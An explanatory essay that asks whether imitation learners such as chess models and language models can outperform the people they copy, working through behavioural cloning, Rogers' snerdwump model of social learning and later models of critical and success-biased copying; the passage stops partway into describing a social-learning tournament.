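# Can an imitator outperform the people it learns from?

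## What it means to learn from demonstrations alone and to exceed the source

Imitation means learning to do something by reproducing what others do. People and other animals learn much of their behaviour this way, as do many robots and game-playing programs. So, in large part, do the language models behind chatbots, since most of their training consists of predicting text that people wrote. A learner that aims only to copy people seems bound to end up no better than they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the reasoning for generative models. Training pushes the model only towards the distribution of human outputs, so one might assume that it can at best match an expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat whether an imitator should outperform its expert as a common point of confusion. They answer that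 it is generally not supposed to, except in a few methods that add some extra mechanism.

Yet some imitators appear to outperform their sources. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on games between people rated at most 1000, and under the right settings it played at about 1500. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point to chatbots that converse equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, a range hardly anyone has. Whether such cases refute the pessimistic argument or fall outside its scope depends on what "copying", "alone" and "better" mean, and each can be taken in several ways.

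### Copying and finding out for oneself

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) draws a basic distinction between individual learning, which is learning directly from the environment, and social learning, which is learning from others. In his example, a rat deciding what to eat can try whatever it finds and wait to see whether it gets sick. Rats are very good at this, which has let them spread into many new habitats, but occasionally one eats poison. A rat that copies an elder's diet runs less risk but misses foods that no elder has tried. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on the evolution of social learning, gives a human example in which eating the mushrooms your neighbour eats is safer than sampling whatever grows in the woods, provided the neighbour is still healthy.

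Language models are social learners under this distinction. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) describes them as having "socially learned" from people, because their training data include effectively everything people have written on the web. People ran the experiments and wrote down some of the results, and the models learned from those records without running the experiments themselves.

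### How a machine copies

Machine-learning researchers usually call the one being copied the "expert", but the experts in the chess study include weak amateurs. The more neutral term "demonstrator" covers any person or simulated expert whose behaviour or output the learner copies. All the demonstrators together make up the source population.

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes a typical case. A human operator uses a keyboard to steer an agent around obstacles to a target in a 3D environment. At each moment, a program records the state (the agent's position and the obstacles nearby) and the action the operator chose. The learner has to use these pairs to build a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each available action in every state. A reward would be an additional number rating an action or its outcome, perhaps a point for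 reaching the target and a penalty for a collision. A pure imitator never receives a reward, so its data don't rate what the operator did.

The simplest way to train a policy from recordings is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with each recorded state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. The training signal is the cross-entropy loss, which for each recorded action is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave that action, so it is small when the policy made the action likely. If demonstrators at a junction turned left 80 times and right 20 times, a policy that gives the two turns equal probability has an average loss of 0.69. A policy that gives the left turn 95 percent has an average loss of 0.64, because each of the 20 right turns has a loss of about 3. The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the policy gives left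 80 percent and right 20 percent. The policy therefore learns the demonstrators' probability distribution whether or not left is the better turn, and if the right turn leads into a wall, even a perfectly trained policy drives into the wall one time in five.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, uses the same loss. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on a program that learned the video game StarCraft II from records of human play, notes that its behavioural-cloning loss is similar to the one used to train a language model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that further training on human-written example answers keeps the pretraining objective, and that this step is called behaviour cloning in reinforcement learning. Pretraining data differ a good deal from demonstrations,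 though, because most people who write text are not demonstrating a task to anybody.

Reinforcement learning works on another quantity altogether. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets the two objectives side by side for a language model that receives a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \text{minimise } -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*) \sim D}[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)]$$

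Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $R$ is the reward and $y^*$ is a demonstrator's response from the dataset $D$. On the left, $R$ scores responses that the model generates, while on the right the responses come from people and $R$ does not appear.

### Better than whom

Ruth, Tom and Iris answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Ruth is right 90 percent of the time, Tom and Iris are each right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. What would a learner have to score to exceed them?

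The three members score 70 percent on average. A learner that copied a randomly chosen member's answer to each question would also score 70 percent, and faithfully copying their pooled answers is roughly equivalent to doing this.

A majority vote does better. All three are right on 32.4 percent of the questions, Ruth and exactly one of the others on 43.2 percent, and Tom and Iris without Ruth on 3.6 percent, which makes 79.2. This is well above the average and well below Ruth. The two weaker voters rescue her on 3.6 percent of the questions and wrongly outvote her on 14.4 percent. (The independence matters, too. If Tom and Iris always gave the same answer as each other, they would win every vote, and the majority would be right only 60 percent of the time.)

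The second standard is the best member's score, which is Ruth's 90 percent. The third is pooled knowledge, the score if every question went to a member who had the right answer, whenever there was one. All three members are wrong together on 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 percent of the questions, so the pooled score is 98.4 percent. This is best read as a ceiling, because reaching it requires knowing whom to believe on each question, and a list of yes-or-no answers doesn't contain that information. In real populations, it can be easier to tell whom to believe, because people often reveal their expertise by what they discuss. For example, lawyers comment on law more than other people do.

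A learner that scores 79.2 percent therefore beats the average person but loses to Ruth, so whether it has outperformed "humans" depends on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues and Abreu and colleagues both define transcendence as beating the best member of the source population, which is the stricter and, for this puzzle, more interesting standard. But how hard that standard is to meet depends on the test. If one exam covers law, cryptography and Russian novels, every individual does badly, since nobody has studied everything. A generalist can then beat the best individual score while still losing to the lawyer on every question of law. This explanation works less well for chess, which is close to a single skill with a single rating.

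A fourth standard, beyond pooled knowledge, is doing what nobody in the source population could do. Luck doesn't count, since coin flips would get half of the remaining 1.6 percent right. Abreu and colleagues built a clear example from invented facts. Suppose one simulated expert has the fact that a certain person works for a certain firm, and another has the fact that the firm is in a certain city. Working out which city the person works in requires both facts, so the answer is, in their phrase, "known by no expert". Pooled knowledge scores zero on such questions because there is no expert to send them to.

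Researchers who study culture often compare what people learn from others with what they could have learned alone. Boyd and Richerson (1996) observe that social learning in other species mostly spreads behaviour that individuals could have learned on their own. Young rats, for instance, come to prefer a food after smelling it on the fur of other rats. Boyd and Richerson find little evidence outside humans of cumulative culture, the build-up of complex behaviour that no individual could learn alone. But exceeding what a lone learner could discover is much easier than exceeding the people one learned from. A boatbuilder's apprentice can learn a skill that she could never have invented and still do nothing her master couldn't do.

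### Accuracy, net benefit and mean fitness

Even with the comparison fixed, "better" can refer to how often the behaviour is right, to how much benefit remains after subtracting what the learner loses by learning it, or to how well a whole population does once the learner is part of it. The numbers Rogers used to draw his main graph show how much these measures differ.

He imagined a species with two possible behaviours, only one of which is right for the environment at any time. Baseline fitness (roughly, expected success at surviving and reproducing) is 1. The right behaviour adds 1 and the wrong one subtracts 1. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour but loses 0.9 to the effort, so its fitness is 1.1. A single copier added to this population avoids that loss by copying someone from the previous generation. There is a 0.8 probability that something has disturbed the environment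 since then, which leaves either behaviour equally likely to be right. The copier is therefore right in the 20 percent of cases without a disturbance and in half of the rest, or 60 percent in all. Its expected gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so its expected fitness is 1.2.

So the copier is wrong four times in ten, while those it copies are never wrong, but it is still better off than they are. The values are extreme, since finding out for oneself uses up nine tenths of the benefit, but the ordering is the same whenever copying uses up little enough of the benefit and the world is stable enough. The third measure gives a different result, because once selection has spread copying as far as it will go, everyone averages 1.1, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

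Machine-learning papers mostly report something like accuracy, and the question of whether an imitator can outperform its source is usually about accuracy too. But the practical case for imitation often rests on net benefit. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list its advantages: a human no longer has to be present when a decision is needed, a compact network can replace a slow algorithm that uses a lot of memory, and training is less demanding than reinforcement learning, which may need thousands or millions of trial steps. An imitator can offer all of these without outperforming its source. Collins and colleagues apply the population-level measure to AI by asking whether a society's collective understanding of the world improves when people can copy a system that copied them.

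### What "alone" allows

Few systems learn from demonstrations alone. Developers train chatbots further on human feedback after pretraining, a stage that Zhang and colleagues note but deliberately exclude from their analysis. A released chatbot that beats a lawyer or a programmer is therefore weak evidence about what imitation alone can do. Each result in the sections below is graded by how much help the learner got beyond demonstrations.

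| Grade | What comes on top of the recorded behaviour |
|---|---|
| Raw demonstrations | Nothing. Outputs follow the learned distribution as it stands. |
| Changed sampling | Nothing in training. Outputs favour the most probable answers more than the learned distribution does. |
| Labels | The data state each demonstrator's skill or each attempt's outcome. |
| Filtered data | Someone has removed the worse demonstrations. |
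| Reward and trial | The learner makes its own attempts, and each attempt gets a score. |

The chess model is a case of changed sampling. Its training data held the moves and result of each game, with no ratings and no reward. The result is a kind of label, but in the transcripts that Zhang and colleagues print, it comes after the last move, so it can't help the model predict any of the moves. They did use ratings to select the games, but they did so to exclude strong players, so this filter worked against the model. The model played best at a temperature close to zero, which means it nearly always chose the most probable move. A purist might object that someone had to choose that rule. The objection has some force when an experimenter tries many settings and keeps whichever wins the most games, since winning is a score, but less when the rule is as simple as "take the most probable answer".

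Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a similar method from 2021 that changes the training but not the sampling rule. It first clones all the demonstrations, good and bad. Then it trains a new policy in which each recorded action counts for more if the first policy gave it a high probability, and it repeats the process several times. It needs no reward, no contact with the environment and no labels of quality. But it assumes that the demonstrators take good actions more often than any particular bad one, which the data cannot confirm.

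Methods that let the learner practise without scoring its success at the task are harder to classify, but they count here as imitation because the target is still the expert's own behaviour. In DAgger, as Santana explains it, the learner acts in the environment, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. In generative adversarial imitation learning, the learner also practises, and it receives a number that measures how hard its behaviour is to tell apart from the expert's. Both methods address a known weakness of behavioural cloning, which is that small errors carry the learner into situations the demonstrations never covered.

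Labels and filters add information about quality. A chess model whose training data included ratings could produce, on request, the sort of move that goes with a high rating. Filtering is a cruder way to use such information. The StarCraft work in *AlphaStar Unplugged* first trained on all the games and then continued on top-tier games only, because the top games alone were too little data to generalise well. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows mathematically why filtering is no longer pure copying. Dropping the bad examples is equivalent to weighting every example by its reward and setting the weight of the bad ones to zero, whereas ordinary training on demonstrations is the special case in which every reward equals +1. Some recent methods let a language model write many answers, then train it on the good ones. Since the model generates its own examples, this is effectively learning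 by trial and reward.

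## Rogers' 1988 model: why cheap copying need not make a population fitter

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers argued over sociobiology, which tries to explain social behaviour, including people's, by natural selection. Most on both sides accepted that selection had shaped the human ability to learn from others, but they disagreed about how far this leads people to learn what helps them survive and reproduce. In Rogers' summary, critics held that biology constrains culture too weakly to matter, so models of genetic evolution explain little about how human behaviour varies. Sociobiologists replied that if learned behaviour tended to lower fitness, selection would have changed or destroyed the capacity for learning it. They concluded that behaviour should tend to raise fitness, whether people inherit it genetically or learn it from one another.

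Many people went further and assumed that if the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection, culture must be adaptive. Rogers defined this claim as meaning that a population with culture has a higher mean fitness than one without. He objected to defining an adaptation as whatever selection produces, because that would make the claim true by definition. Under his definition, the claim is far from obvious, because population geneticists had known for decades that selection can fail to maximise mean fitness, and often does when a type of individual does worse as it becomes more common.

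Both sides offered their premises as general truths about culture or evolution, so a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute them. Rogers therefore invented a species, the snerdwump, with just enough culture for the question to arise.

### The snerdwump

Snerdwumps live in an environment that switches from time to time between two states, and behaviour that helps in one state does harm in the other. Some snerdwumps are individual learners and the rest are copiers. Each copier adopts the behaviour of one member of the previous generation, its "cultural parent", who may or may not be its biological parent. Snerdwumps inherit their way of learning genetically, and selection makes the fitter kind of learner more common.

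Rogers argues first from a graph that plots fitness against the share of copiers in the population. The fitness of individual learners is a horizontal line, because neither what they learn nor the effort it takes depends on what anyone else does. The fitness of copiers is a falling curve. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner, so the copied information is only one generation old. Copiers then do better than individual learners if copying takes little enough effort and the environment changes slowly enough. If everyone copies, nobody checks the environment, so the behaviour they copy is many generations old, and Rogers assumes that information this old is worthless.

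The curve crosses the line somewhere in between. Copiers are fitter than individual learners when they are rarer than at the crossing, so their share grows, and less fit when they are more common, so their share shrinks. The population therefore settles at the crossing, where copiers and individual learners are exactly as fit as everyone would have been if copying had never appeared. The exact shape of the curve depends on who copies whom, but the conclusion holds as long as the curve falls steadily from above the line to below it.

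### Deriving the two fitnesses

The algebra needs a payoff for each combination of behaviour and environment. There are two of each:

| | Environment in state 0 | Environment in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 0 | $w+b$ | $w-b$ |
| Behaviour 1 | $w-b$ | $w+b$ |

Here $w$ is baseline fitness and $b$ is the benefit of behaving appropriately. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability $u$. A disturbance leaves the environment equally likely to be in either state, so the state changes with probability $u/2$. A snerdwump that guessed would be right half the time and have an average fitness of $w$.

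An individual learner always finds the right behaviour, but the effort uses up a fraction $c$ of the benefit, through lost time and energy or the risk of meeting a predator. Its fitness is

$$w_I = w + b(1-c).$$

For a copier, it matters how many generations ago a snerdwump learned the behaviour first-hand. If a share $p$ of the population copies, then with probability $1-p$ the copier's cultural parent was an individual learner, and the information is one generation old. With probability $p(1-p)$, the cultural parent copied an individual learner, and the information is two generations old. In general, the information is $\tau$ generations old with probability $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$.

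The environment has stayed undisturbed for all $\tau$ generations with probability $(1-u)^\tau$. In that case the behaviour is still right and the copier gains $b$. If there has been even one disturbance, the old information is no better than a guess, so gains and losses cancel on average. Adding up over every possible age gives

$$w_S = w + b\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} p^{\tau-1}(1-p)(1-u)^\tau.$$

Taking $(1-p)(1-u)$ outside the sum leaves $1 + p(1-u) + p^2(1-u)^2 + \dots$, a geometric series that adds up to $1/(1-p(1-u))$. Copying may also have a cost of its own. Rogers lets it use up a fraction $s$ of the benefit, which gives the final form:

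$$w_S = w + \frac{b(1-s)(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}.$$

The sum runs over all past generations, so it requires $p$ to have stayed constant long enough for the full mixture of fresh and stale behaviour to build up. Rogers justifies this by supposing that culture changes much faster than genes, so the mixture settles before $p$ has changed much.

Setting $w_S$ equal to $w_I$ and solving for $p$ gives the share of copiers at equilibrium:

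$$\hat p = 1 - \frac{(1-c)u}{(1-u)(c-s)}.$$

This lies between 0 and 1 if $u$ is above zero and $(1-u)(1-s)$ is greater than $1-c$. The second condition means that the first copier to appear is fitter than the individual learners around it; otherwise, copying never spreads.

### Working the numbers

The example in the previous section used the values from Rogers' graph, which are $w = b = 1$, $c = 0.9$, $s = 0$ and $u = 0.8$. With these, the copiers' formula becomes

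$$w_S = 1 + \frac{0.2(1-p)}{1-0.2p}.$$

At $p = 0$ this gives the lone copier's 1.2, as before. A population of only copiers has 1.0, no better than guessing. The curve meets the individual learners' constant 1.1 at $p = 1 - 0.08/0.18$, or about 0.56.

The lone copier is fitter than its neighbours only because copying, unlike research, carries no fitness penalty of its own. The copier is right 60 percent of the time instead of always, which lowers its fitness by 0.8, but it avoids the 0.9 penalty for doing the research and ends up 0.1 ahead.

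While copiers are few, the population's mean fitness also rises. When a quarter of the population copies, copiers have a fitness of about 1.158 and individual learners still have 1.1, for a mean of about 1.114. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of online notes that recomputes the graph in code, shows this rise and the return to the baseline at equilibrium. The mean peaks at just under 1.115, when 29 percent of the population copies. At that point copiers still have a fitness of about 1.15, against 1.1 for individual learners, so selection keeps making them more common. Each additional copier makes the information in circulation slightly more out of date for all the other copiers, but the harm to them doesn't stop copying from spreading. If something outside the model held the share of copiers at 29 percent, the population could keep the gain.

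By the time the population reaches equilibrium, its behaviour is much worse. Individual learners are still always right, but copiers are now right only 55 percent of the time, so the population as a whole is right 75 percent of the time, down from 100 percent before copying appeared. The average benefit has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while the average fitness lost to learning has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4. These changes cancel exactly, so mean fitness stays the same even though the population makes more mistakes.

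Rogers measures how well behaviour matches the environment by the correlation between them. Whenever copying can spread, the correlation at equilibrium is

$$r = \frac{1-c}{(1-u)(1-s)}.$$

The numerator is the fraction of the benefit that an individual learner keeps, and the denominator is the fraction that a lone copier can expect. For the values above, $r$ is 0.5. He regards this equation as the model's main result, and it has a surprising consequence. A more stable environment makes $u$ smaller and the denominator larger, so $r$ falls, and the population behaves *less* appropriately. Here is what happens when only $u$ varies:

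| Chance of disturbance per generation | Fitness of a lone copier | Share of copiers at equilibrium | How often the population is right | Mean fitness at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 56% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 89% | 60% | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 97% | 56% | 1.1 |

A more stable environment makes copying more rewarding, so copiers become more common before they lose their advantage. Reducing the fitness lost by copying has the same effect. Within this range, the only way to raise fitness at equilibrium without increasing the benefit of correct behavior is to reduce the fitness lost through *individual* learning.

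Rogers also used the correlation to judge the sociobiology debate. It is always above zero, so selection constrains what snerdwumps learn, but it can be close to 0 or close to 1 depending on the fitness penalties in the model. He therefore rejected both extreme positions as general principles. Which foods are worth gathering may change too fast for tradition to be much use, which could explain why anthropologists had predicted the diet of Aché foragers in Paraguay quite well with a model that ignored culture. Hunting techniques are hard to work out alone and go out of date slowly, so he expected such models to predict them poorly.

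Rogers warned readers to treat these applications with some scepticism, since they depend on how realistic the model is. One reason is that heavy copying and well-matched behaviour occur together only in a very stable world. For 90 percent of a population to copy while $r$ is 0.9, the environment would have to change only once every 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. If the environment is stable enough, selection should favour fixed behaviour over any kind of learning. The counterexample itself depends less on realism, because an imaginary species only has to be consistent with how selection works.

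### Free riders on information

The outcome is easier to understand as a free-rider problem. Kameda and Nakanishi's *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?* treats the group's stock of knowledge as something like a public good. Whoever finds something out bears the whole burden, while anyone can use the result. A similar pattern occurs in animals that feed in groups, where "producers" find food and "scroungers" follow them to it. Scroungers do well when there are many producers to follow, but badly when they are mostly among other scroungers.

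Kameda and Nakanishi also observed free riding in an experiment. Japanese students played 60 rounds of a computer game in which they guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in. A correct guess earned 30 yen, and in one version players could pay 15 yen for a hint that was sometimes wrong. Students who saw some of their group's previous guesses bought the hint less often than students who played alone, and the gap widened as the game went on. The groups still earned more on average than the students who played alone, but unlike Rogers' snerdwumps, which either search or copy for life, people can switch between the two from round to round.

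The result can be explained without mentioning stale information. *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (2020) attributes it to individual learners having the same fitness however many of them there are. Strategies that coexist at equilibrium must be equally fit, since otherwise one would be replacing the other. So if any individual learners remain, everyone has the same fitness as they do, and the details of how copying works cannot change the mean. Copying can raise mean fitness only if it displaces pure individual learning altogether or also benefits individual learners.

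*Model 18: The evolution of social learning* simulates a world that never changes, which is an example of displacement. Copiers take over almost completely, and mean fitness clearly rises because their knowledge never goes out of date and they avoid the loss of fitness that comes with doing research. The tutorial describes this as a solution "in a way", if one is willing to assume that environments never change.

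Other simulations with different assumptions also find that a population does equally well with or without copying. Collins and colleagues reran the model with 1,000 agents, an environment that changed in only 1 percent of time steps, and individual learning that often failed. In the long run about 58 percent of agents behaved appropriately, whether or not they could copy one another. The drawback of individual learning in this version is a lower chance of success, so accuracy is the same with and without copying, whereas among snerdwumps copying lowered it.

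The equality is also an average over time. In the simulation from *Rogers' Paradox*, a chapter of an online textbook, mean fitness swings above and below the level of the individual learners. Copiers multiply while the environment is steady and suffer when it changes, after which individual learners recover. The original model has only two possible states, so an outdated behaviour can become right again by luck when the environment flips back. The chapter instead makes every change lead to a state nobody has met before. If every disturbance in the snerdwumps' world did the same, a lone copier would be right only 20 percent of the time and have a fitness of 0.4, and copying would never get started. At the slower rate of change used in the chapter, copying does spread, but mean fitness is still no higher on average than the individual learners' level.

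In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. When copiers learned from their neighbours and offspring settled next to their parents, copying could spread even while it pushed mean fitness below that of individual learners. *Does Culture Evolve?* notes that copiers do best where they border on individual learners, because there they get fresh information without gathering it themselves. This suggests how copiers at the front can keep spreading while those behind them mostly copy each other. Rendell and colleagues found other conditions in which copying raised the mean, so the exact equality in Rogers' model holds for a population in which anyone may copy anyone.

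### What the result implies for a single imitator

The result applies to a population at evolutionary equilibrium and doesn't imply that copying is a bad choice for an individual. A lone copier among individual learners is fitter than any of them, and even at equilibrium copying is no worse than learning individually.

Rogers' result is also not evidence that an imitator can't be right more often than the people it copies. In his model, snerdwumps that learn individually are always right, so the best a copier can do is tie. The default settings of *The evolution of social learning* make individual learners right only half the time, which leaves room for improvement, but each copier still takes its behaviour from one randomly chosen predecessor. With a 10 percent chance that the environment has changed since then, a lone copier is right 45 percent of the time. It can't compare several predecessors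 or tell which of them knows best, so the model can't be used to test whether doing so would help.

The problem of stale information does carry over to a single imitator. A perfect copy can still be wrong because the world has changed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) distinguishes such a copy, "a faithful version of something no longer true", from a poor copy of something that is still true. A chatbot that gives the name of a minister who has since resigned has this problem even if it learned from its training text flawlessly.

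The equality of fitness in Rogers' model doesn't apply to language models in the same way. Among snerdwumps, the share of copiers changes as the fitter type multiplies, until neither type is fitter. The developers of a language model choose how much text to train it on, how recent the text is and how many copies to run. Nothing in that process pushes the model's performance down until it equals that of the people who wrote the text. Gathering the text and training the model may be expensive, but the developers pay for this once and the model can then answer many questions, whereas every snerdwump has to learn afresh.

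A similar process could still occur among the people who use such a system, since it doesn't require genes, only learners who switch to whatever benefits them more. Collins and colleagues explain the paradox in terms of incentives, since easy copying tempts individual learners to stop investigating, which reduces the supply of fresh information that made copying worthwhile. If people stop investigating because asking a machine is easier, the machine may likewise have less new information to draw on. Whether this happens depends on how people respond and how developers update their systems, neither of which is part of the 1988 model.

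### Why researchers call it a paradox

Rogers presented the model as a counterexample to a common assumption, and the name "Rogers' paradox" came later. Rendell and colleagues say the result "is not inherently paradoxical" but seems to conflict with culture's role in humans' ecological success and population growth.

That success is hard to dispute. *Does Culture Evolve?* recounts the expedition of Burke and Wills, who set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. They ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases Aboriginal Australians process into flour. Without proper processing, nardoo destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers seem to have died of the deficiency in country where other people were thriving. A person learning alone might not have discovered the right method in a lifetime, and the people who knew it had learned it from others.

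Copying was supposed to explain why humans do so well, but in the simplest model of it, copying doesn't make the population any fitter. Rogers didn't doubt that human culture is adaptive, so he drew the natural conclusion that it has something the culture of his model's imaginary snerdwumps lacks. According to Kameda and Nakanishi, Boyd and Richerson re-examined Rogers' argument in 1995 and found it logically correct as long as copying's only benefit is that it spares the copier the burden of individual learning.

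Rogers listed four features that his model omits and that might make culture adaptive, though he couldn't say how much each one matters:

- Fit individuals are no more likely than others to become cultural parents. A starving snerdwump attracts as many copiers as a thriving one.
- Copiers have no bias towards better behaviours. They take whatever their cultural parent does, even if something more useful is on view nearby.
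- Nobody improves a behaviour after copying it, so copied information can only lose value as it ages.
- The choice between copying and finding out doesn't depend on how good the available information is. A copier copies even when the result is plainly failing.

The last of these is perhaps the least realistic, because an animal that gets sick from a copied food can usually try something else. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) studied learners that copy first and investigate for themselves only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. These learners typically have a higher fitness than pure individual learners.

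## Conditions under which copying does raise a population's performance

When Boyd and Richerson re-examined Rogers' model in 1995, they also found that, in general, copying raises mean fitness if it reduces the fitness lost to individual learning or makes that learning more accurate. Copying does neither among snerdwumps, because each snerdwump uses only one of the two kinds of learning. According to *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, the indiscriminate copying in Rogers' model arguably accounts for only a very small minority of social learning in the wild.

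In most of the models where copying helps, something sorts good behaviour from bad before copiers settle on what to do. This may be the copier, the demonstrator, an earlier generation or natural selection. A pure imitator can't sort behaviours by their results, so it depends on one of the others to do it.

### Learners that check what they copy

Critical social learners copy first and investigate only when copying fails. Suppose all the snerdwumps learned this way and everything else stayed as Rogers had it. They would all end up with the right behaviour, because any that copied the wrong one would investigate, and investigation never fails. The environment changes state between generations with a probability of 0.4, so they would investigate only 40 percent of the time. Their average fitness would be 2 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.64, compared with 1.1 in Rogers' equilibrium.

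Enquist and colleagues studied a more realistic case in which both kinds of learning can fail. Let $p_s$ be the probability that copying produces the right behaviour and $p_i$ the probability that individual learning does, and let $c_s$ and $c_i$ be the fitness each one uses up. If the right behaviour adds 1 to fitness and a wrong one adds nothing, a formula that Rendell and colleagues give for critical learners reduces to

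$$w_{\text{crit}} = p_s + (1-p_s)\,p_i - c_s - (1-p_s)\,c_i.$$

A pure copier gets $p_s - c_s$. The critical learner therefore gets $(1-p_s)(p_i - c_i)$ more, which is positive whenever individual learning is worth doing.

For example, suppose individual learning succeeds half the time and lowers fitness by 0.2, copying lowers fitness by 0.02, and the environment stays the same from one generation to the next with a probability of 0.9. A single critical learner among individual learners copies the right behaviour 45 percent of the time and finds it alone in half of the remaining cases. It is therefore right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the individuals it copies. As critical learners become more common, their fitness rises because there is more good behaviour to copy (*Model 18*). Once everyone is a critical learner, the share who are right settles at 0.5 / (1 − 0.9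 × 0.5), or about 91 percent.

So a learner that copies can be right more often than its demonstrators, provided it can reject what it copied and then try something else. Under the grades of help set out earlier, this counts as reward and trial, because the learner finds out whether the behaviour worked.

Critical learning is also hard to displace once everyone uses it. Enquist and colleagues found that it is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can spread, unless copying is highly unfaithful, the environment is highly variable, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning. How often individual learning succeeds makes little difference to its stability.

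The strategy requires learners to recognise failure. In Rendell and colleagues' version, a learner can tell that a behaviour doesn't suit the environment without knowing which behaviour would. That is plausible for a food that makes an animal sick within hours, but less so for cassava, an example used in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020). Cassava root contains cyanide, and people make it safe by fermenting, drying and cooking it over several days. Some symptoms appear only after someone has repeatedly eaten badly processed cassava, so a cook who skips a step may notice nothing wrong with the meal.

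A conditional social learner reverses the order, trying individual learning first and copying only if that fails. In the example above, a population of conditional learners is right just as often as a population of critical learners, but everyone in it has to start with individual learning, which is more demanding than copying.

| Population | How often it is right | Fitness used up by learning | Net benefit |
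|---|---|---|---|
| Individual learners | 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Conditional social learners | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Critical social learners | 91% | 0.06 | 0.85 |

When wrong behaviour earns nothing, a learner does better to start with whichever method gives more success for the effort. Copying should therefore come first if $p_s/c_s > p_i/c_i$, where $p$ is the chance of success and $c$ is the effort required, for copying ($s$) and individual learning ($i$).

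Enquist and colleagues found critical learning clearly superior, but Rendell and colleagues found many cases in which conditional learning won. In Rendell and colleagues' model, the environment varied from place to place, so a neighbour's behaviour was often wrong for the learner's own location. Critical learners therefore frequently had to learn individually after copying, and lost fitness from both. Wrong behaviours also brought some benefit, and more if they were nearly right. A conditional learner whose own attempt failed could copy a nearly right behaviour from a neighbour, whereas a critical learner rejected that behaviour, tried for itself and sometimes ended up with a random one. Critical learning, which starts with copying, generally won only when individual learning reduced fitness around ten times as much as copying did.

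In *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, Ehn and Laland (2012) mention evidence that other animals often try for themselves first and copy when this doesn't work. They speculate that teaching and language made copying accurate enough for our ancestors to switch to copying first. They acknowledge that there is little hard data on this.

### Copying the most successful

If Rogers' copiers chose the most skilled individual instead of a random cultural parent, the population could improve even when almost every copy was worse than the original. Joseph Henrich showed how in a 2004 model of how a population's size relates to its skills.

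Everyone in a population of $N$ tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy loses an amount $\alpha$ of skill, but the results vary, and a few learners do much better than the rest. The model represents this variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, whose spread is $\beta$. Two properties of this distribution give the result. The best of $N$ people is expected to exceed the population's average by $\beta \ln N$, and the average copy falls short of the best person by $\alpha - 0.577\beta$. The change in average skill over one generation is the first quantity minus the second:

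$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Average skill therefore increases when $N$ is greater than $e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, only about one copier in 150 surpasses the person they copied, and a population needs at least 84 people to improve. With 50 people, average skill falls by about $0.5\beta$ per generation, while with 200 it rises by about $0.9\beta$.

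The average copier in this model never catches up with the person it copied. The population improves because a rare learner surpasses that person, usually through a lucky mistake or guess, and everybody in the next generation recognises and copies this learner. With perfect copying, the whole population would reach the best member's level in one generation and then stay there.

Recognising the best person to copy is the hard part in practice. According to *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, learners filter out poor solutions when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but improve more slowly when payoffs are noisy or delayed. A learner may also need rewards of its own to learn whom to copy. Researchers have catalogued at least 26 social learning strategies, including "copy the majority" and "copy successful others", and *Feature-based reward learning shapes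 human social learning strategies* argues that ordinary reward learning explains key parts of this collection. If that is right, a learner that never sees a reward lacks what it needs to develop such strategies.

### Demonstrators that choose for the copier

A copier can also benefit from a choice that someone else made. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports on a computer tournament that happened to test this on a large scale. Entrants submitted rules for when simulated agents should learn from others and when they should learn alone.

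The agents faced a "restless multi-armed bandit", a standard puzzle that resembles choosing among slot machines whose payouts change over time. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024), which reused the basic design, describes 100 possible behaviours, most with low payoffs and a few with high ones. In each round an agent makes one move. INNOVATE teaches it a random new behaviour, OBSERVE teaches it one that another agent is performing, and EXPLOIT performs a behaviour it already knows. Only EXPLOIT earns a payoff, so an agent earns nothing in a round it spends learning. Agents that earn more have more offspring, which inherit their parent's rules, and an entry's score is its share of the population near the end.

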